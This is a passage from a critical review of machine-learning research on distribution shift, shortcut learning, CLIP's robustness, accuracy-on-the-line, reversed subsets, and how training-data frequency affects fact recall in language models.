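Results from early in training fit this account. After one pass through the Waterbirds images, average accuracy was 93.8%, close to what the background alone would give, but accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the networks must have been following the background almost always. Accuracy in the worst group reached 60.0% only after 300 passes. This supports the idea that networks learn the shortcut first, but it doesn't show that they do so because the shortcut is simple. The background is both easy to extract and right on nearly all the training images, and Sagawa and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

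CelebA, the celebrity photo dataset used for the hair-colour figures given earlier, has a similar imbalance. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, and gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. After one pass through the training data, average accuracy was 94.6% and worst-group accuracy was 25.0%. After 50 passes, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the shortcut is a word such as "never" or "nothing", which often signals that two sentences contradict each other. Only 1,521 of its 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first.

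Waterbirds gives the strongest evidence of the three because the experimenters chose the backgrounds themselves. The birds themselves can't be too hard to recognise if networks recognise them on water. In CelebA, nobody controlled who appears, so photos of blond men might be harder for some other reason, such as shorter hair. The counterexamples were too few to have much effect on an average, but there were enough to learn from, since other training methods reach much higher worst-group accuracy with the same images.

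### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Larger models learn from far more varied data, which might supply the missing counterexamples. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For instance, a model might answer that it is raining because the image shows an open umbrella, even though the sun is out.

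Yang and colleagues started with the 11,225 of 55,911 questions in public test sets that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a misleading feature, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of those, the team generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points higher without the feature.

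All 15 models tested did worse on the original 124 questions than guessing would. The best model scored 37.9%, while guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

These figures describe models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the method of selection exaggerates the problem. GPT-4o's score of 15% means little, because the test was built around its errors. Chance also affected the final filter. With only ten pictures of each kind, a model that is right half the time regardless of the misleading feature would still show a gap of 30 points or more about 13% of the time, and a question could pass on any of three models. The results show that specific misleading features can fool capable models, but not how often this happens in use. Nor do they show that the original training data caused the errors, because nobody varied those data.

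Yang and colleagues did control what happened next. They gave two open models, Llama 3.2 (11B) and Qwen2.5-VL (7B), further training on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others:

| Further training on | Llama, new shortcuts | Qwen, new shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
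| Original shortcut questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated shortcut pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Adding ordinary questions to the training data helped little or not at all, so the content of the added examples mattered, not just their number. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole picture. But the models also did worse on ordinary questions, which suggests that they may have learned a different shortcut, distrusting obvious answers. This would work on the shortcut examples, where the obvious answer is always wrong, but fail on ordinary questions, where it is usually right. Mixing ordinary questions in with the shortcut examples recovered part of the lost performance.

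### Training CLIP without drawings

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, seemed to work unusually well on new domains. It learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Earlier models, trained on ImageNet's labelled photos, typically lost about 12 points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP also did far better than those models on sketches and paintings.

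*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five explanations for CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the phrases used in testing, and the objective of matching images with text. To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one set of models to match these photos with their text and another to predict class labels for the same photos. On shifted test sets, both sets of models lost about as much accuracy as is typical for models with the same accuracy on the standard test set.

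They then tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr but largely dropping the language. One network learned features from the images alone, then learned classes from labels made by simple searches of the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, while CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the test phrases or the matching objective did not reproduce CLIP's robustness, and earlier work that trained on random subsets had ruled out the number of images. That left the distribution of the training images as the main cause of the robustness.

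This doesn't show what about the distribution helped. A varied set of photographs might teach a model features that carry over to drawings, or the web images might simply include many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these possibilities by removing from the training data 8.3 million images that resembled a test set of sketches more closely than any ImageNet photo did. CLIP seemed to be generalising, since its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would have scored about 14%.

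But the team had removed only the closest matches. A sketch of a dog might be gone while sketches of cats, horses and chairs remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, later estimated that at least 11 million drawings had survived a similar, broader filter. ("Drawings" here includes paintings, clip art and other pictures with simplified textures.)

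This time they removed the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, and kept only images on which the classifiers were confident. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million drawings. They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of equal size and tested it on collections they had cleaned in the same way:

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
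|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million drawings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million drawings | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without drawings was less than half as accurate on drawings as the model trained on the random sample. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so its low accuracy on drawings was not due to learning less overall. Replacing 13 million photographs with drawings more than doubled accuracy on drawings and barely affected accuracy on photographs. The relative loss on drawings was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs within that range did not make up for the missing drawings.

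With the total number of images fixed, a mixture of drawings and photographs gave the best overall accuracy, but the paper is inconsistent about the best ratio. The text gives a ratio of drawings to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption gives one between 1:1 and 3:1. In another experiment, the team added drawings to fixed sets of photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

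Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", where OOD stands for out-of-domain. For drawings, the experiment supports much of this, since more than half of the accuracy that had looked like generalisation to a new domain depended on drawings in the training set. But "merely" is too strong, because the photo-only model still scored 17.8% on test sets with between 200 and about 1,000 classes, where guessing would score 0.5% at most. Training on photographs also made later learning from drawings more efficient. The photo-only model also kept CLIP's usual robustness on new test sets of photographs, including one with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, although its 57 million web photos may well include similar scenes.

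Two details could shift the results in opposite directions. The photo filter was 95% to 98% precise on hand-labelled samples, so a few drawings may have stayed in and helped the photo-only model. The team also didn't match the objects in the two sets. If some objects appear mostly in drawings, part of the gain from adding drawings came from seeing those objects at all. Training the study's 28 or so CLIP models took about 8,000 hours on high-end processors, but the largest training set was only about a seventh the size of the original CLIP's. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales and for other domains, which is plausible but is an extrapolation.

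### Leaving out one kind of program step

A programming language allows much tighter control than a loosely defined domain like drawings, because experimenters can specify exactly which steps a model has practised. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a small language and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to execute programs in it. At each step, the model looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or rewrites an expression. Software around the model deletes finished intermediate work, so the model never has to read more than 4,096 tokens (words or symbols) at once.

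The training programs were random and mostly meaningless, and none took more than 128 lines to execute. The model then executed 252 programs written by people, including binary multiplication and logic puzzles, without a wrong token. The longest took 7,552 lines. These programs were unfamiliar, but their individual steps were like those in the training data, which Xu and colleagues had designed to include unusual forms of those steps.

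They also describe a model trained on one version of the data that contained no calls to functions without arguments, such as "helper()". On a test program that used such a function, this model got 7 tokens wrong in 3,544 lines, all of them around those calls. These errors made the program fail. The main model, whose training data included such calls, made no errors there.

The model also made a mistake on a long list, when it had to copy 52 updates in one step, more than in any step it had trained on. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, wrote "obj182" instead of "obj47", and then copied the remaining 200 or so tokens correctly. The right name was in the text it was copying, but it was not among the model's ten most likely predictions. The output was still well formed, so a format check would have missed the mistake. The main model, which had more long lists in its training data, got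 that token right.

Each failure comes from a single program, and Xu and colleagues chose these two forms because they expected trouble, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. But they link particular errors to particular gaps in the training data more closely than the image experiments do. They also show how hard it is to cover every case in training. The language has only a short, fixed list of rules, and the training data contained many function calls, but the model's designers still had to think of including calls with no arguments.

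## Comparisons of many models on shifted test sets

Experiments that remove training data can show what causes a failure, but each new question needs another round of training. Researchers can instead compare many models that are already trained. They score each model on an ordinary test set, which comes from the same distribution as the training data, and on a shifted one, then plot one score against the other with one dot per model. The plot shows how much accuracy drops under the shift, and whether the models that do best on ordinary cases also do best on shifted ones. This comparison gives weaker evidence about causes, because the models usually differ in several ways at once.

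### ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and WILDS

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new test set intended to have no distribution shift from the original. The team repeated the process used to build ImageNet's test set almost ten years earlier, taking photos from the same website and a similar period, asking paid online workers which ones showed a given object, and keeping ten per class, or 10,000 in all. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

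Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If years of competition on the same test images had led researchers to tune their models to those images, the newest models would have lost most of their advantage on the new photos. The choice of photos affected accuracy more than any such tuning. Recht and colleagues built two further test sets from the same pool, favouring photos that more workers had picked. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three contain correctly labelled photos of the same kinds of object, so a detail of data cleaning changed accuracy by about 14 points.

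ObjectNet is a much harder test. People usually photograph a chair upright and from the front, so a model can come to rely on that. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had nearly 6,000 online workers photograph household objects at home, with the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle chosen at random. They kept 50,000 photos of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. On photos of those 113 kinds, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet photos. Seven human annotators scored around 95% in a preliminary test.

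Because the conditions were random, Barbu and colleagues could measure how much each one affected accuracy. The difference between best and worst was about 15 percentage points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. Retraining the last layer of one network on ObjectNet photos raised its accuracy from 29% to 39% with eight photos per class, and to only 50% with 64.

A lower score on a shifted test may also mean that the new cases are harder for any model. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to count where farmers plant them closer together. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues dealt with this where they could by training a second model partly on data from the test domains and scoring both models on the same cases. If the second model does well, the cases can't be too hard. They had enough data to do this for four of their ten datasets:

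| Task and measure | What differs in the shifted test | Comparison score | Shifted score | Same test cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos (F1, which combines misses and false alarms) | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| Genetic changes in cell images (accuracy) | Experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
| Activity of molecules (average precision) | Molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | No |
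| Wheat heads in field photos (accuracy) | Places and growing conditions | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| Toxic comments (accuracy) | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 | No |
| Land use in satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| Wealth from satellite images (correlation) | Countries | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Star ratings from reviews (accuracy) | Reviewers, scored at the 10th percentile instead of the average | 71.9 | 53.8 | No |
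| Code completion (accuracy) | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

The largest drop, for toxic comments, is the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, which can exist without any shift. The four controlled comparisons are the best evidence that shift itself lowered accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

These drops are large, but they can be regular. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to old methods such as nearest neighbours. It plotted each model as a dot, with accuracy on the original test set along one axis and accuracy on the shifted set along the other. On many shifts, the dots fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², which is 1 when every dot is on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images of land use. Training for longer, or on more data from the same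 distribution, moved a model along the line but not off it.

The line is straightest on a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy by the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and

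probability of a right answer = Φ(s − τ)

where Φ is the area under the bell curve up to that point. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on both test sets, so the probit on one set is a linear function of the probit on the other. A rough check with ImageNetV2 supports this. If the new photos lower every model's probit by 0.35, models with 82.9%, 56.5% and 35.1% accuracy on the old test set should get 72.6%, 42.6% and 23.2% on the new one. The actual figures were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%.

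This explanation assumes that skill is a single quantity, so that a better model is more likely to be right on every image. Shortcuts would violate that assumption, because they improve accuracy on ordinary images but cause errors on others.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data does not hold for every shift. On tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Adding random noise to small photos also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photos. On camera-trap images, models trained from scratch followed a different line from models first trained on ImageNet.

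When there is a line, it gives a fairer measure of robustness, because a model may do well on a shifted test simply by being better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define *effective robustness* as

ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy the line predicts from the ordinary test

For a model with 80% accuracy on the old test set, the line predicts about 69% on ImageNetV2. If the model scores 72% on ImageNetV2 instead, it is about 3 points above the prediction, and this difference is its effective robustness. CLIP lost about half as many points as earlier models and had an effective robustness of roughly 6 points.

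Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to make them robust. Most of those methods did not improve accuracy on unaltered photos from new sources, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. Only training on more varied data helped on several such shifts, and the gains were small. Three of the better examples had an effective robustness of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 points. The quantity of data alone was not enough, since two models trained with the same collection of 300 million images scored 1.1 and −0.23. This fits the later finding that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the distribution of its training images.

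It is tempting to infer from the line that developers need only improve average accuracy, and the rest will follow. Miller and colleagues are more careful. They say that choosing the best model on the ordinary test is enough *if* the relevant shifts follow the line, and they reject the idea that researchers should work only on ordinary accuracy. (*Agreement-on-the-line*, a related pattern described in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), can help predict shifted accuracy without labels.)

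The fitted line is also much less useful for choosing between two models with similar scores than for choosing between a good model and a poor one, even when the correlation across a wide range of models is high. For example, the first- and fourth-ranked models on the old ImageNet test, at 82.9% and 82.5%, tied at 72.2% on the new one.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Each dot on these plots shows a model's average accuracy over the whole shifted test set. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 80% of shifted cases and the wrong answer on 20%. Model A relies on the shortcut and scores 95% where it works and 30% where it fails, for an average of 82%. Model B relies on it less and scores 80% and 60%, for an average of 76%. Model A has the higher average, but it is right only half as often as Model B on the cases where the shortcut fails.

 

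Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in seven shifted test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted cases each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ordinary accuracy. Because there are too many subsets to try one by one, OODSelect gives every case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty if they do not add up to the chosen size.

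Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset they report for each test set, with correlations on the probit scale. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| Shifted test set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
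| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in photos from a new collection | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals at a new camera trap | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
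| Objects in sketches | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive at hospital 5 and for the sketches, so the reversal in those two cases depends on how far apart a few models are.

In the most striking result, models trained on four public X-ray collections to judge whether an image shows any abnormality were tested on a fifth. On a subset of 40,000 images, 56% of the test set, the rank correlation was −0.98, meaning the order of the models was almost completely reversed.

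In MIT's news summary, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi makes a stronger claim than the paper does, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range matches the subset sizes in the paper, but the test for those sizes was only a correlation of −0.3. At the top of the range, better models tended to do worse, which does not show that the best model became the worst.

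OODSelect can combine cases where the order of the models is strongly reversed with cases where the models hardly differ, and the whole subset will still count as reversed. So 77% is not the share of patients for whom a model that is better overall does worse. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. If a better model gains 2 points overall but loses 1 point on the 77%, it must gain about 12 points on the remaining 23%. A hospital might reasonably accept that exchange, provided it knew which patients the model would serve less accurately.

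### Whether the search creates the reversal

With tens of thousands of cases to choose from, a search could presumably find some subset that makes good models look bad. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to find the subsets, 20% to choose settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. In a further test on the X-rays, the models in the final check had different designs from those used in the search, and the reversal became weaker but remained. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets of the same size, and subsets chosen at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

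Testing on held-out models is the most convincing precaution. If skill were a single quantity, the search could still pick images that weak models had got right by luck, but new weak models would not be lucky on the same images, and the reversal would disappear. Since it persisted in the held-out models, models with high ordinary accuracy must share some tendency that hurts them on these images.

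But Salaudeen and colleagues held out some models but no images, so they chose each subset using models' answers on the same images on which they reported the reversal. The result doesn't show that new X-rays from the same hospital would split the same way, and it gives doctors no rule for identifying patients in the affected group. A stronger test would learn such a rule from half of the images and check it on the other half.

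The cause is also uncertain. Shortcuts would explain the negative correlation, but so would wrong labels in the test set, because a better model would give the true answer more often and be marked wrong for it. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the cases that most models got wrong. The correlation in those cases was usually near zero, which suggests that label errors are not the whole explanation. But it was −0.44 among the 7,500 hardest X-rays, so label errors could still contribute.

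The share of X-rays with no abnormality was nearly the same in the subset (39%) as in the full test set (38%), so the search is unlikely to have just favoured models that call more images abnormal. Images labelled with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A 7-point difference in how common the conditions are seems weak evidence for this. Comparing the models' accuracy on all patients with these conditions would test the claim more directly.

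In their preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling unlike cases. In the conference version, they changed this to "can be", which their evidence supports well.

### Label noise and stronger shifts

Errors in the training labels can turn the usual positive correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy negative across a whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images that other researchers had assembled so that region was a shortcut for land use. They corrupted the training labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive without the label noise, and positive but weaker among networks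 that had not fitted all the noisy labels.

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some irrelevant detail of the image. Relying on such details may do little harm on ordinary cases but cause errors when a shift changes them. In simulations, adding more data with the same rate of label errors raised accuracy on ordinary cases but lowered it on shifted ones, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. This qualifies Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples, since memorising can reduce accuracy under shift when some labels are wrong. The label noise and the shortcut in these simulations were both artificial and strong, so the results show a possible cause of failure but not how common it is.

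A benchmark also usually tests only one strength of shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that good results under a mild shift were a poor guide to results under a slightly stronger one. They added noise at ten levels to images of handwritten digits. Small networks trained to minimize average loss, and selected for their accuracy at level 4, scored 77.8% at that level, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. A larger network scored 97.4% at level 4, 84.0% at level 5 and 54.8% at level 6.

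### What these benchmarks can show about current models

The drops on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and WILDS are for models from 2012 to 2021, so they don't measure the size of the gap today. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested a more recent kind of model, vision-language models, on their reversed subsets without further training. The reversal disappeared, and correlations with ordinary accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 1.00.

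Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. The vision-language models had no special training on the "ordinary" hospitals or cameras, so both test sets may be unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, both may have been in the training data, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the comparison is no longer between a familiar distribution and an unfamiliar one.

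Web-scale training creates this problem for all such benchmarks. Barbu and colleagues anticipated part of it by putting a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet photo, so that people could search for copies in training sets. The border cannot help them find similar images, such as other photos of overturned chairs. CLIP's accuracy on drawings fell sharply when it was trained without drawings, which suggests that similar images can matter as much as copies.

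When a model's training data is undisclosed, a high score can still show that it handles the kind of image in the test, provided it has not memorised the answers, but not that it would handle a kind it has never seen. A low score on images of overturned chairs, for example, still reveals a weakness, whether or not the training data included them.

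## Studies that count how often facts and concepts appear in training data

When a model's training data are public, researchers can count the documents or images that bear on each test item and compare the count with the model's accuracy. They can study much larger models this way than in most retraining experiments, and the counts show how rare each item was, not just whether it came from a shifted test set. But the result is only a correlation, and it depends on what the researchers decide to count.

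### Counting documents about a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, the subject and answer of the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used entity linking, which identifies the person, place or thing each name in a text refers to. The count is rough, because a document can mention both without saying where Dante was born. Of 300 documents the team checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

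The count still predicted accuracy. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents in the training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports a similar result for nanochat, a small model with known training data, which was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were frequent in that data as on questions whose answers were rare.

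Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that they were hard only when answered from memory. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Language models showed the same pattern when they received the right paragraph along with the question.

To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, the team took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remaining data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, which the original model already answered badly. This is good evidence that the documents mattered, though the new model was also trained on about 30% less data for 30% fewer steps,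 and the team describes no comparison model trained with random documents removed.

Page views are easier to collect than counts from training data, and they can be used even when a model's training data is secret. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used them to build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. The scores may overstate what the models had stored, because some answers are easy to guess, such as a person's country from their name.

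Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models tested. The BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of about 300, while 10¹⁸ parameters is more than five million times the size of the largest one.

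### What a log-linear relation implies

Image models show a similar dependence on frequency. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models, including versions of CLIP and programs that generate pictures from text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets, requiring each concept to appear in both the image and its caption. Performance followed a log-linear relation, which for accuracy is

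accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training examples of the concept and b is the gain from having ten times as many. To gain g more points, n has to grow by a factor of 10^(g/b).

The BLOOM results can serve as an illustration. Accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents grew a thousandfold, so b is about 10. If the line between those two results is straight, the cost of each further gain is:

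| Documents about a fact | Accuracy | Extra documents needed for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 90 |
| 100 | 35% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 90,000 |

Raising accuracy on one common fact from 55% to 65% would take 90,000 more documents, and the same number split among 1,000 rare facts could raise accuracy on each from 25% to 35%. But collecting ten times as much web text with the same mix multiplies every fact's document count by ten and raises accuracy on each by the same number of points, so the gap between common and rare facts stays the same until accuracy on the common ones nears 100%. Combining different sources may not change the mix much either. Kandpal and colleagues found that the ranking of facts by frequency was nearly the same across five text collections, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

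These calculations assume that higher frequency causes higher accuracy, but the log-linear relation comes from comparing different concepts within one dataset. Models could do better on common concepts for another reason, such as having more near-copies of the test images in their training data. Udandarao and colleagues checked this by removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but the log-linear relation remained. It also held for a model trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. Near-copies don't explain the relation, but neither check changed the frequency of one concept while holding everything else fixed.

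The team also collected 130,000 photos of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty versions of CLIP scored up to 20 points lower on these photos than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a tropical kingbird also looks much like other kingbirds. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap shrank as ImageNet scores rose.

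Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, directly changed how often countries appeared in the training text. They trained small language models on web text plus some example comparisons, then asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country appeared more often in the text. They then picked by position in the question, and only later learned to pick the larger country. When the team chose text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference became much weaker and the models learned the right comparison sooner.

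A model can use how often a country is mentioned as a shortcut for judging its area, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. The shortcut fails for France, which has about three times as many mentions as Brazil in the training data of OLMo-2, an open family of models, but a much smaller area. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared in every task. In the small models, some of the frequency bias lasted until late in training. A model can therefore choose a common answer over a rarer one even when it has learned something about both.

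### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

When a model answers a PopQA question wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish these cases. They ran it on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model has *encoded*, or stored, a fact, the team gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continues the passage or answers a question placed after it. To test recall, the team asks four questions without the passage. Two follow the order of the text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

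The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tests with the passage, and as known if it passes all four questions without it. Reasoning is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. The team tests fact recall both with and without reasoning, but always tests encoding without it, so that a fact the model deduces isn't mistaken for one it has stored.

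The best models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to produce 25% to 33% of them without reasoning (26% to 34% according to the paper's results section) and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning let models designed for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not produce without it, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored.

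Smaller models more often fail to store the facts at all. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The older models that Kandpal and Mallen studied may well have lacked many rare facts, as both teams supposed. WikiProfile suggests that storage is no longer the main obstacle for the largest models, at least for facts of this kind.

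Fact recall also accounts for most of the remaining difference between popular and rare facts. The table compares results for Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning on facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last row is the product of the first two.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Known, among encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
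| Encoded and known | 84.2% | 59.8% | 24.4 points |

Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between popular and rare facts would shrink by about 3 points if it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, and by about 20 points if it produced encoded rare facts as reliably as encoded popular ones. Calderon and colleagues say this gap often exceeds 25 points in leading models, so Gemini 3 Pro is one of the better cases. Reasoning reduced its gap to 12.5 points.

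The scoring rules exaggerate this contrast, because passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose the passage made no difference to a model, so that it passed every test with the same probability, 93% for popular facts and 77% for rare ones. If the tests were independent, 99.5% of popular facts and 94.7% of rare ones would count as encoded, but only 75% and 35% would count as known. The model would show a small gap in encoding and a large gap in fact recall, even though it had no particular difficulty with recall.

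Real tests of the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is probably smaller. Some of the other results support the distinction more directly. GPT-5 produced 83% of encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when the questions were reversed. But when the models only had to pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder. The link between the band and the club was evidently there in both directions, but the models had trouble producing the name.

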